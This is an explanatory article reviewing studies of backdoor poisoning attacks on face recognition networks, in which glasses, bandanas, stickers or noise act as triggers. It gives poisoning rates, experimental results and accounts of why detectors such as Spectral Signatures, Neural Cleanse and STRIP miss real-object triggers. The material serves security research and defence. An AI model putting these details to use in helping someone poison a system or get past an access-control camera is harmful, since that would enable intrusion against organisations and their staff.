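The figures also depend heavily on which person the attacker targets. If the target has 100 photographs, adding 57 poisoned ones makes them 36% of that person's total, and training uses each of them about 258 times. If the target has 5,000, the poisoned ones make up about 1%, and training uses each one about 8 times. The attacker in this study has not seen the training data, so does not know which case applies.

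### The wrong pair of glasses

To check that only the right key works, Chen and colleagues put other reading glasses and sunglasses on the faces and counted how often the network misidentified people as the target. The rate was 0% for every wrong key they tried. They dropped the 0.85 threshold for this test, so even an uncertain answer would have counted if the target ranked first. The rate was also 0% for wrong patterns in the blending attack and for other photographs in the single-photo attack.

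The network had therefore learned a more specific rule than "glasses mean the target". The ordinary training photographs probably helped. If some of the 1,283 people wear glasses in their clips, those frames are labeled with the wearers' own names, and a network that treated all glasses as the key would misclassify them.

The control does not show how closely a key must match the right one. Chen and colleagues did not rank the wrong keys by their resemblance to it, so a similar pair of glasses might still trigger the backdoor.

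### Two checks that missed the poisoned photographs

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the victim could find the poisoned samples before training. The victim could try counting the photographs under each name, since the attacker gives all the poisoned ones the same label. But this wouldn't help with this dataset, because the number of photographs per person already varies widely. Tel Aviv University lists between one and six clips per person, with clips ranging from 48 to 6,070 frames, so 57 extra frames under one name would not stand out.

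But that depends on the data. The company with the face recognition lock has about 100 photographs of each employee. If it found 157 under the director's name, it would have good reason to check them.

The other check looks for unusual images. Chen and colleagues averaged all the training images into one mean image, measured how far each image was from it, and removed the 5% that were farthest away. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values:

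d(x) = √ Σᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ)²

Here m is the mean image, and Σ sums over all pixel values, indexed by i. The check discards about 30,000 images from a set of 600,000. Chen and colleagues tested it against the single-photo attack and the faint-accessory attack, and it removed no poisoned samples in either case.

A rough calculation shows why it misses faint glasses. An image of 47 by 55 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 7,755 values. If the faint glasses cover a tenth of the picture and change each value there by 30, the image moves a distance of about 835. If a brighter lamp raises every value by 30, the image moves about 2,640, more than three times as far. Differences in lighting, pose and background therefore hide the effect of the glasses.

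The check could hardly have caught the single-photo attack, because it measures how far each image is from the average of all images and does not use their labels. The poisoned samples in that attack are ordinary photographs with a little noise, and only their labels are wrong.

Tran, Li and Mądry had more success in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They trained a network on the suspect data and recorded its internal representation of every image with a given label. Then they found the direction in which these representations varied most, removed the images farthest out along it, and trained again from the start. The signal was too weak when they tried the same method on raw pixels. It was stronger inside the network, presumably because training had amplified whatever feature gave away the label.

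They tested this on CIFAR-10, using single pixels and small shapes as triggers. When they poisoned 250 images, equal to 5% of the clean images with the target label, the attack succeeded close to 90% of the time. After the removal and retraining, the network misclassified images containing the trigger at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's.

Their theory also explains which share of the data matters. The method is certain to work if the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images are far enough apart:

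(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the images with that label, and σ is the largest spread of either group in any direction. For 57 photographs under an average person's name, ε is about 11%, and the averages must be about 7.4σ apart. For five photographs, ε is about 1%, and the distance rises to about 24σ. Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary, but whatever its value, an attacker who adds fewer photographs is harder to detect in this way. NIST likewise reports that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large part of it.

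A buyer who has only the finished network cannot use any of these checks. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that searches the network itself for an accessory that activates a backdoor, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The method's five best guesses included the right accessory 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying candidates one after another.

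Someone who has the training data could also look through the photographs of the people an attacker would most want to impersonate. Chen and colleagues made the glasses hard to see, but in the blending and glasses attacks the poisoned photographs still show other people's faces under the target's name. With 57 poisoned samples and a target who has an average number of photographs, about one in nine of the photographs under that name would show someone else.

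## The 2017 face recognition study: real glasses in front of a camera

An attacker in front of a camera cannot edit glasses into the picture and has to wear real ones. These reflect light, slip down the nose and look different from the side, so a backdoor that works on edited photographs might fail on a person. To test this, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing each of two pairs, red-framed reading glasses and black sunglasses.

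### Fifty photographs of five friends

Each friend posed in each pair of glasses from five angles, which gave 50 unedited photographs, 25 for each pair. In some, the friend had turned so far that the camera captured little more than the side of the glasses.

Chen and colleagues could not simply poison the training set with some of these photographs and test on the rest. If the same friend appeared in both groups, the network might have learned the friend's face instead of the glasses. They therefore used a leave-one-out design, which for the sunglasses works as follows:

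1. Set aside the five sunglasses photographs of one friend.
2. Give the 20 sunglasses photographs of the other four friends the target label and add them to the training set.
3. Add between 0 and 180 edited photographs with the same label. These show faces from the YouTube collection with a picture of the same sunglasses blended faintly over the eyes.
4. Train the network and test it on the five photographs from the first step.

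They did this for each friend in turn and for both pairs. They used 20 to 200 poisoned samples in total, at most about 0.03% of the training set.

This test is stricter than the digital ones because the network was not trained on the faces it is tested on. It is also easier in one respect, because the friends were apparently not among the 1,283 people in the dataset, so the network had no correct name for them. When Chen and colleagues pasted glasses onto faces from the dataset, the glasses had to make the network output the target's name instead of the name it had already learned for that face.

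Chen and colleagues found that the attacker needs both real and edited photographs when the edited glasses are faint. They do not explain why. The real photographs show how the glasses look through a camera and from several angles, but on only four faces, and the network could fit them by memorising those faces. The edited photographs put the same glasses on many more faces, which makes the glasses a more useful clue. (In the larger study from 2021, edited images alone were enough to make real objects work as triggers.)

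The real photographs also make the attack easier to discover. These 20 pictures plainly show four people in the same glasses, labeled with somebody else's name, while the glasses in the edited pictures are faint and hard to see.

### What one photograph out of five means

Each person had five test photographs, so the attack success rate for each can only be a multiple of 20%. The table gives the main results for DeepID, the nine-layer network from the digital tests, using the study's numbering of the friends.

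| Glasses | Friend tested | Poisoned samples | Test photographs classified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Persons 2 and 3 | 40 | 5 of 5 |
| Sunglasses | Persons 1, 4 and 5 | 200 | at most 4 of 5 |
| Reading glasses | All five | 80 | at least 1 of 5 |
| Reading glasses | Person 5 | 200 | at most 4 of 5 |

In these tests the edited training photographs contained faint glasses. Success rates rose when Chen and colleagues pasted the glasses in at full strength, and 20 to 40 poisoned samples could then create a working backdoor. Even so, with 200 samples the attack succeeded on only two of the five photographs (40%) of Person 4 in the reading glasses. Clean accuracy did not change in any of the tests.

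Chen and colleagues conclude from the 20% figure that for any person there is at least one angle from which the reading glasses work, but their data support this for only five people. Even one successful photograph is still good evidence that the backdoor can work on a new face, because an accidental match is unlikely. A random guess among 1,283 names would pick the target less than once in a thousand tries, and the network also had to give that name a probability above 0.85.

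However, one photograph is weak evidence of how often the attack works. If the five photographs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be 0.5% to 72% after one success in five, and 48% to 100% after five. The real uncertainty is larger, because five photographs of one person resemble each other and the angles were not a random sample of how people approach a door.

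The differences between the friends are just as uncertain. The difference between five successes and four is a single photograph, and a reflection on a lens could account for it. The finding that sunglasses work better than reading glasses is more credible because the digital tests with faint glasses support it. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* describes the 2017 results with real glasses as mixed and notes the small set of images.

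If the friends' photographs all came from the same camera and room, the network could have relied partly on the lighting or colour balance. The edited photographs make this less likely, since they share only the glasses. Chen and colleagues again report a rate of 0% for wrong keys, but they do not say whether these were real glasses in front of a camera. They also report no test of the friends without glasses, which would have been a simple check.

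### Printed frames made for one face

Glasses had already misled face recognition in 2016, without any poisoning. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured patterns on spectacle frames so that a network would mistake the wearer for somebody else. They assumed an attacker who knows the network's design and weights but cannot change its training data.

To find the pattern, they reversed the usual roles in training. Training keeps the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas Sharif and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted the colours of the frames. They looked for the pattern r that minimises

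Σ L(f(x + r), t) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r)

The sum runs over photographs x of the wearer, f is the network, and L is the loss when the target t is treated as the right answer. TV(r) is large if neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and it is included because a camera may not capture such jumps. NPS(r) is large if the pattern uses colours that the printer cannot produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms. The search starts from frames in a single colour and runs for up to 300 steps, which takes about 4.4 hours on a laptop when 30 photographs are used. Printing a pair of frames cost about 22 cents.

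Three of the researchers wore the frames, and each tried to impersonate one person on a network with 10 names and another on a network with 143. In four of the six attempts, the network gave the target's name for at least 87% of the photographs. In the other two, it did so for about 16%. That fell to zero when Sharif and colleagues required a minimum probability of 0.85 on the smaller network and 0.90 on the larger one. (Chen and colleagues took their 0.85 threshold from this study.) Sharif and colleagues point out that succeeding about one time in six may be enough if a door allows unlimited tries. The same applies to the reading glasses that worked in one photograph out of five, especially if the wearer can find the right angle and repeat it.

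The printed pattern is tailored to one wearer because the search for it uses only photographs of that person, but different people can wear the glasses that Chen and colleagues used.

Later work has narrowed the difference somewhat. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, trained a second network to design the eyeglass frames. They filmed wearers moving their heads and measured how often the face recognition network identified the wearer as the target. On average, it did so in 70% of video frames with the new method and 31% with the 2016 method.

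The researchers also designed frames using photographs of 100 people and tested them digitally on others. A set of ten pairs was enough for 92 to 94% of these other people to avoid recognition, meaning that the network gave them some wrong name. To make it give a chosen name, an attacker still needed frames designed for the wearer.

According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), researchers have since made fabric masks with universal patterns, which are meant to work on many faces. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports that physical attacks on face recognition often still require special fabrication and equipment, or optimisation for one identity. Ordinary glasses require neither, and a guard who inspected them would find nothing unusual.

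### VGG-Face: 37 layers trained on clean faces

Chen and colleagues then tested whether a large amount of clean data would protect the victim, using VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that Parkhi and colleagues had trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept the first 37 layers as a fixed feature extractor and trained only a new last layer, for 50 epochs, on images of the 1,283 people from the YouTube collection and the poisoned samples. Without poisoning, this network classified 99.56% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.83% for DeepID.

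The fixed layers limit what the poisoned samples can do. The last layer computes the target's score from the internal representation h(x) of a photograph x:

score = w·h(x) + b

If x′ is the same photograph with the trigger, the score changes by

w·(h(x′) − h(x))

Training can change only w and b. If the glasses barely affect the representation, h(x′) − h(x) is small, and the last layer has little signal from which to learn the backdoor. A good face recognition network should produce similar representations of a person with and without glasses, so one might expect clean pretraining to weaken this kind of backdoor.

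The digital results partly support this. For each of the two networks, the table gives the number of poisoned samples, followed by the attack success rate.

| Trigger | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph with slight noise | 5 samples: 100% | 5 samples: 100% |
| Random pattern | 115 samples: 97.43% | 11 samples: 99.86% |
| Hello Kitty cartoon (strength 0.05 in training, 0.2 in the test) | 230 samples: 95.70% | 1,154 samples: 92.70% |
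| Purple sunglasses at full strength | 57 samples: about 90% | 230 samples: 93.13% |
| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 57 samples: above 90% | 1,154 samples: 95.12% |

Chen and colleagues say that VGG-Face required ten times as many samples as DeepID for the faint sunglasses. That slightly understates the difference, because 577 samples, about ten times as many, gave only 85.44%. The next number they tried was 1,154, about twenty times as many.

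The random pattern needed only 11 samples. Coloured noise over the whole picture looks nothing like a face, so it may push the representation in a direction that ordinary photographs never push it. The last layer could then use that direction much as the toy model uses t, the input that is zero for clean examples. The comparison with DeepID is rough because 115 was the smallest number of samples that Chen and colleagues reported for the random pattern on that network.

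The real glasses worked about as well on VGG-Face as on DeepID. With faint glasses in the edited photographs, Person 5 in the reading glasses reached 100% on VGG-Face after 20 poisoned samples, while 200 had not been enough on DeepID. If those 20 samples include the 20 real photographs, as the counts do elsewhere in the study, the attack used no edited photographs. With full-strength glasses, Person 4 reached 80% after 40 samples on VGG-Face, compared with 40% after 200 on DeepID.

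Chen and colleagues conclude that the clean data gave no additional protection against real glasses. They do not explain why the pasted sunglasses became much harder to use while the real pairs did not. The test faces may be part of the reason. VGG-Face recognises the people in the dataset almost perfectly, so pasted glasses have to overcome a very confident correct answer, but it has no correct answer for the friends. Each comparison also uses only five photographs, so the apparent advantage of VGG-Face could be chance.

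This test does not show whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor, because the clean training came before the poisoned training. Later studies tested this by taking networks that already contained a backdoor and fine-tuning them on clean photographs.

In the VGG-Face test, the backdoor can only be in the last layer, because training on the poisoned samples did not change the other 37. A company that replaced this layer and trained a new one on clean photographs would therefore remove the backdoor. The same reasoning does not apply to DeepID, because Chen and colleagues trained all its layers on the poisoned data.

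### From still photographs to a working door

All the test images were still photographs, but a door camera records a stream of pictures. If the system opens the door after one confident match, the wearer gets many chances in a few seconds. If it requires several matches in a row, glasses that work from one angle in five will probably fail.

Chen and colleagues varied the angle but report no tests at different distances or in different light. Sharif and colleagues tested their printed frames in light ranging from roughly the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. One wearer avoided recognition 88% of the time with frames designed for such changes, but only 40% of the time with frames designed without them. Ordinary glasses may cope better with changes in light, since they do not rely on a finely tuned pattern of colours.

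Both networks also chose from a fixed list of people, but many face recognition systems have no such list. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) notes that earlier backdoors in face recognition usually let an attacker impersonate one chosen person. It proposes a backdoor for systems that compare faces, which could let an attacker impersonate any enrolled user.

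The 2017 study did not involve any company's deployed system either. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoors that require changes to the training data "far from feasible", since attackers often know little about the system. This objection applies less to an insider on the data collection team, who does not need to know the network's design. But it is strong if the company buys a finished network and only enrols its staff, because the insider's photographs are then never used for training.

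Finally, the study included no check for a live face. Many systems need one to reject printed photographs and masks, and *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) places it before the recognition step. Such a check would seriously hinder someone who held up a printed picture to use the single-photo backdoor. It might do little against the glasses, because their wearer is a live person with an uncovered face. The 2025 paper also shows that attackers can poison the check's own training data so that it accepts certain fake faces.

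## Seven everyday objects as triggers: the 2021 follow-up study

Chen and colleagues had too few photographs to measure how often real glasses activate a backdoor. Emily Wenger and five colleagues at the University of Chicago ran a larger test, published in 2021 as *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and used seven ordinary objects as triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (one outlined, one filled in), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings.

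### Ten volunteers, each tried as the target

In 535 of the photographs the volunteer has none of the objects, and in the other 2,670 the volunteer wears one. Wenger and colleagues took them with a phone, indoors and outdoors. For each attack they chose one object and one target person, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They put 80% of the clean photographs in the training set with the correct names.
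2. They added randomly chosen photographs of volunteers with the object, all labelled with the target's name, until these made up the intended poisoning rate.
3. They trained a network on this set.
4. They measured clean accuracy on the remaining clean photographs and the attack success rate on the remaining photographs with the object.

They repeated this with each of the ten volunteers as the target and averaged the results.

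Wenger and colleagues used three common networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, that had already been trained to recognise faces on large public collections. They replaced each network's last layer and trained only the last two layers. They also enlarged the training set with mirrored, rotated and slightly shifted copies of the photographs.

As in the 2017 study, the attacker can only add photographs and does not know the network. This attacker also needs pictures of people from the training set wearing the object. Because the selection in the second step is random, the same volunteers appear in the poisoned training photographs and in the test. Chen and colleagues had avoided this overlap by leaving one friend out. The network could not fit the data by memorising faces alone, since each volunteer's clean photographs carry the right name. But the results are weak evidence of how well an object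 would work when worn by a stranger.

### Six objects that work and one that does not

The table gives results at a poisoning rate of 25%. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 100 / 10 | 99 / 10 | 100 / 10 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 94 |
| Bandana | 100 / 98 | 100 / 99 | 94 / 98 |
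| Dot stickers | 98 / 100 | 90 / 98 | 90 / 96 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 90 / 99 | 92 / 95 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 90 / 99 | 93 / 95 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 97 / 95 | 94 / 81 |
| Earrings | 92 / 69 | 89 / 58 | 63 / 85 |

Networks without a backdoor have an attack success rate of 10%, presumably because photographs of the target count as successes. Leaving those out would lower the other figures slightly. For example, the rate for earrings on ResNet50 would fall from 58% to about 53%.

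The white tape worked only 81% of the time on DenseNet, although Wenger and colleagues say that every object except the earrings worked more than 90% of the time. They also call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is true of the sunglasses, since they lowered it by at most one percentage point. But the dots and both tattoos lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 99% to 90%, or about ten more errors on roughly 107 clean test photographs. A customer who expected 99% would probably reject that network.

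An attacker who only supplies photographs cannot adjust the training, but may not need to. Wenger and colleagues tried several step sizes and found that those that gave a low loss on clean photographs also inserted the backdoor, so a victim who tunes the training for ordinary accuracy inserts it unintentionally.

### Why the earrings fail

The earrings worked poorly as a trigger even when more of the training data was poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 40%, their success rate on VGG16 reached only 80%, while clean accuracy fell to 75%. Their small size is unlikely to be the reason, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

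Wenger and colleagues looked at class activation maps, which show how much each region of a picture contributed to the network's answer. In a network with an earring backdoor, the maps highlighted facial features whether or not the person wore the earrings. The network gave little weight to the edge of the face, where earrings hang.

To test this, they edited the images to place the earrings at different angles and distances from the centre of the face, and trained three new networks for each position. The attack success rate fell as the earrings moved outwards. They then moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck and trained again. The next table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, for both positions.

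| Trigger and position | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings, on the face | 100 / 99 | 85 / 98 | 93 / 100 |
| Earrings, off the face | 91 / 69 | 88 / 58 | 63 / 86 |
| Bandana, on the face | 100 / 98 | 100 / 99 | 94 / 98 |
| Bandana, off the face | 93 / 72 | 66 / 88 | 64 / 95 |
| Sunglasses, on the face | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 95 |
| Sunglasses, off the face | 90 / 81 | 78 / 73 | 82 / 100 |

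On VGG16, moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and earrings in the middle of the face worked as well as any other trigger. On DenseNet, by contrast, sunglasses had a higher success rate on the neck (100%) than on the face, although clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

According to Wenger and colleagues, accuracy falls when the network can hardly detect the trigger and instead associates some feature of the faces in the poisoned photographs with the target's name. It then misclassifies clean photographs that have the same feature. In a network with an earring backdoor, misclassified clean photographs did tend to be given the target's name. Such errors also make some of the high success rates less impressive. DenseNet, with a bandana on the neck as the trigger, misclassified 36% of clean photographs. If it gave all of those the target's name, it would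 give that name to about 46% of clean photographs, counting the target's own, even without the bandana.

As with VGG-Face in 2017, the fixed layers may partly explain the earring result, because an earring probably changes their output very little. In the BadNets digit experiment, the corner dot worked even though it lay outside the digit, but Gu and colleagues had trained every layer on the poisoned data. Wenger and colleagues do not report training every layer with earrings as the trigger, so their results do not separate the effect of the earring's position from the effect of the fixed layers.

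### Hats and headbands that set off the bandana backdoor

In the 2017 study, the wrong pair of glasses never activated the backdoor, but in the 2021 study, real objects other than the trigger often did. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, such as hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were especially likely to do so.

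The sunglasses backdoor was more specific. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the network had been trained on photographs of people in glasses labelled with their own names. When Wenger and colleagues removed these three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. People wearing glasses in the 2017 data may also have made that study's backdoor more specific, if there were enough of them.

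Such false activations can expose a backdoor, because someone would investigate if a network identified half the people wearing hats in an office as the director. Wenger and colleagues found that an attacker can reduce false activations by also adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects, but adding photographs of five other bandanas did not eliminate them. This suggests that defenders should test a face recognition network on people wearing many ordinary accessories, including ones that nobody suspects. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), which uses real objects as triggers in correctly labelled photographs, includes 8,104 photographs of ten other objects for this kind of test.

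### Blur, video and pasted objects

Because cameras do not always produce sharp pictures, Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them and added random noise, each at increasing strength, without changing the training data. The sunglasses and the bandana kept triggering the backdoor even when the damage visibly lowered clean accuracy. With some of the smaller objects, attack success and clean accuracy fell together. Poor image quality is therefore no protection, because a network that can still recognise people can usually still detect the trigger.

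The researchers also filmed volunteers in a new location, wearing the bandana, and extracted stills of their faces. The backdoor worked on 95% of the stills. These images are closer to what a door camera would record than the original photographs are, although they show the same people.

Another test gave the attacker less control over the data. Wenger and colleagues combined the photographs of their ten volunteers with photographs of 65 public figures from an existing collection, and let the attacker poison only the volunteers' photographs. The attacker poisoned a quarter of these, and the target was one of the public figures. The success rate was 100% for the sunglasses, 97 to 99% for the bandana and the tattoos, 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape. The study's supplement reports success rates above 95% for the sunglasses and the bandana in further tests with up to 500 people.

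An attacker may not be able to photograph anyone wearing the object. Wenger and colleagues therefore cut the sunglasses and the bandana out of a photograph, pasted them onto clean training pictures, and tested the network on people wearing the real ones. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. Chen and colleagues had needed real photographs in addition to pasted ones, but their pasted glasses were faint.

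### Why 25% and 0.01% are not comparable

Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to poison 15 to 25% of the training data. The 57 photographs in the 2017 study were about 0.01% of its training data, less than a thousandth of that rate. Most of the gap comes from the different sizes of the two datasets. The next table gives the estimated number of poisoned photographs at each rate, assuming that every person has an average number of photographs.

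| | Poisoned photographs | Share of all photographs | Share under the target's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, DeepID, pasted sunglasses | 57 | 0.01% | 11% |
| 2017, VGG-Face, pasted sunglasses | 230 | 0.04% | 33% |
| 2021, at the lower rate | about 76 | 15% | 64% |
| 2021, at the higher rate | about 143 | 25% | 77% |

The 2021 study's training set contained only about 428 clean photographs, so even 76 poisoned ones were a large share of it. The 2017 study used a similar number of poisoned photographs.

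The two attacks differ in the last column. At a rate of 25%, about three quarters of the photographs under the target's name are poisoned, and nearly all of those show someone else, so anyone who opened that folder would notice. In the attack on DeepID, the target's real photographs were still a clear majority.

The 2021 study trained only the last two layers of its networks, so VGG-Face is the fairer comparison from the 2017 study. Different definitions of success also affect the comparison. The 2017 study required a probability above 0.85, while Wenger and colleagues accepted the network's top choice at any probability.

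The similar absolute numbers fit Manoj and Blum's theory, in which only the number of poisoned examples matters. But in practice, networks train on data in batches, so the share can matter too. Le Roux and colleagues gradually lowered the poisoning rate for a face recognition network with a small pasted patch as the trigger. At 0.05% the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time, and at 0.01% it failed almost completely. Each batch held 1,024 photographs, so a poisoned photograph appeared about once every two batches at the higher rate and once every ten at the lower. They think the network forgets the trigger between one poisoned batch and the next. There seems to be no universal minimum, since 0.01% was enough in the 2017 study, which used a different network, trigger and training procedure.

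### Four detectors and their assumptions

Wenger and colleagues then tested four published backdoor detection methods on their networks, excluding the earring trigger. Each method relies on an assumption about how a trigger behaves.

**Neural Cleanse** examines the trained network. For each name, it searches for a small change to the picture that makes the network give everyone that name. If one name needs an unusually small change, the method reports a backdoor. It assumes that a small, fixed pattern can imitate the trigger. It flagged 60% of the networks with a dot backdoor, 30% with white tape, 10% with sunglasses, and none with the bandana or either tattoo. A bandana covers much of the face and looks different from every angle, so a small pattern may imitate it poorly. Size cannot fully explain the results, though, because the method also missed both tattoos, which are small.

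**Spectral Signatures**, a method by Tran and colleagues, flags training photographs whose internal representations are outliers among those labeled with the same name. It found 41 to 45% of the poisoned photographs. After Wenger and colleagues removed the flagged photographs and retrained the model from scratch, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%, probably because enough poisoned photographs remained. Removing 44% of 143 poisoned photographs would leave 80, about 16% of the data, and their results on poisoning rates suggest that this is enough for most of the objects to work as triggers.

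**Activation Clustering** compares neuron activity across the training photographs and tries to separate the poisoned ones as a group. It assumes that the trigger activates different neurons than clean photographs do. It missed 35 to 76% of the poisoned photographs and wrongly flagged 58 to 74% of the clean ones, so its output was nearly useless.

**STRIP** works when the network is in use. It blends each incoming picture with several random clean pictures and checks whether the answer changes. The measure is the entropy of the network's output,

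H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the i-th name. If the network is certain of one name, H is 0. If it gives ten names 10% each, H is about 3.3. An ordinary face blended with other faces should produce uncertain, changing answers and a high H. A strong trigger should produce the target's name every time and a low H. STRIP therefore assumes that the trigger remains effective after blending. A pasted square of bright pixels often does, but real tape or a real tattoo fades into the other picture. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean pictures raised a false alarm, STRIP caught only 11 to 41% of the pictures with a trigger.

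Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering assume that pictures with a trigger produce different neuron activity from clean pictures. Wenger and colleagues measured how far this assumption fails by computing the correlation between neuron activity on clean pictures and on pictures with the real object. It was 0.60 to 0.86 in the last convolutional layer and 0.33 to 0.74 in the last fully connected layer, where 1 would mean identical patterns. They suggest that networks trained on faces already represent objects such as sunglasses and scarves, whereas a pasted block of random pixels is new to them. In the BadNets traffic-sign networks, by contrast, separate groups of neurons responded to the pasted trigger.

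This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The sunglasses had the lowest correlation, yet neither method found them much more easily than the other objects. The heavy poisoning may also have contributed to the failure. A method that looks for outliers relies on the poisoned photographs being a minority, but here they made up about 77% of the photographs labeled with the target's name, so the target's real photographs may have been the outliers. Wenger and colleagues do not report how the four methods perform on pasted patterns at the same poisoning rate, which would have shown how much of the failure is due to the objects being real.

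### When the trigger looks different at the door

Another objection to using real objects as triggers is that a network may respond only to the exact pattern it was trained on. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested this by pasting a square as the trigger onto photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 pixels wide. When they moved the square by two or three pixels, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Making the square darker also weakened the attack, but making it brighter did not, which matches the 2017 finding that a stronger pattern works better.

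The same weakness makes a simple defence possible. The defender can shrink each picture by four pixels and place it at random within a blank border before the network classifies it. This requires neither clean photographs nor access to the weights. On one network, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 91.9% to 87.6%.

However, Li and colleagues found that this weakness comes from the training data. When they randomly flipped and shifted the poisoned images before training, the same attack succeeded 100% of the time despite the defence. They also printed some images and photographed them from near and far. In the examples they show, the backdoor trained on flipped and shifted images worked and the ordinary one failed.

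This probably explains much of the success in the 2021 study. Real photographs show an object at many angles and in different light, and Wenger and colleagues added mirrored copies, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 10% of the image size. Their networks therefore did not learn to depend on the sunglasses being in one exact place. Shrinking or shifting the picture would probably do little to stop the trigger from working, although Wenger and colleagues did not test this.

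*Trembling triggers* examines the same problem in a face recognition network that can name 2,622 people and has a backdoor inserted by other researchers. The trigger is a square pattern computed from the network. Moving the square or covering part of it weakened the attack most, and shrinking it weakened the attack far more than enlarging it did. Sharpening the picture had almost no effect, and compressing it lowered the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point. Changes too slight for people to see never brought the success rate below 50%.

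Eight volunteers also held a printed copy of the square next to their faces in front of a webcam. The print worked about as often as the digital version, but the network's confidence was generally lower, which could matter for a lock that requires a probability of 0.85.

In *Trembling triggers*, the attack worked better on pictures in which the square did not touch the face. The faces in those pictures were often small, and even the network without a backdoor had trouble recognising them. The poisoned network tended to give the target's name whenever it could not recognise a face, so this finding need not contradict the rule that a trigger must be on the face. When the researchers moved the square towards the centre of the picture, the success rate rose, as one would expect from the 2021 results.

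### Systems that must also reject strangers

Every network in the 2021 study chooses from a fixed list of names. A system with an open list compares embeddings instead, and reports a match if the distance between two of them is below a threshold:

d(e₁, e₂) ≤ δ

Here e₁ is the stored embedding of an enrolled person, e₂ is the embedding of the person at the door, and δ is the threshold. A stranger's embedding should be farther than δ from every stored embedding. Because the network outputs an embedding rather than a name, a trigger has to move different people's faces to the same region of the embedding space, while different people's faces without the trigger stay apart.

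Voth and colleagues proposed training such a backdoor with a loss function they call Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, which they tested with real and digital triggers. Their method requires control over the training, because an attacker who only supplies photographs cannot change the loss function. Le Roux and colleagues needed only poisoned data for their attack, in which an accomplice enrols wearing the trigger. In their tests on separate networks, two different people wearing the same trigger matched up to 100% of the time.

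They also tried the attack without the accomplice, by training a trigger that would match many enrolled people at once. This worked at most 15.2% of the time.

A complete system has more parts than the network that computes embeddings. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 versions in which one network finds the face, another checks that it belongs to a live person, and a third computes the embedding. They put a backdoor in one network at a time and calculated a survival rate:

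survival rate = share of faces found × share accepted as live × share of pairs matched

The table gives four results from one of these systems, in per cent. All the triggers are digital.

| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Found | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Small patch | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| Embedding | Faint wave pattern over the face | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |
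| Live-face check | Glasses from the 2017 study | 97.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Face finder | Faint wave pattern over the face | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |

The patch made almost all pairs of faces match, but the live-face check rejected about four out of five pictures before matching, even though the people in them were real. A test of the embedding network alone would not have shown this. It is less clear how often the check would reject a person holding or wearing a real object, because a pasted patch may itself look like forgery.

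In the last row, only the face finder has a backdoor. It reports the eyes and mouth in the wrong places, so the system rotates the face before passing it on. The live-face check and the embedding network had never been trained on such distorted faces, and they accepted and matched nearly all of them. A company that inspects only the embedding network could therefore miss the backdoor that does the most damage.

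Le Roux and colleagues also tested a real object, a beige sticky note that people held up to the camera. They poisoned the embedding network's training data with 20 photographs of the note and then photographed ten people over two days. About 70% of the pairs of pictures taken on the same day got through the whole system, compared with only about 20% of those taken on different days. They attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to a real break-in, because the accomplice would normally enrol some time before the attacker arrives. Covering two sides of the note with a hand, or drawing a large circle on it, made the attack fail.

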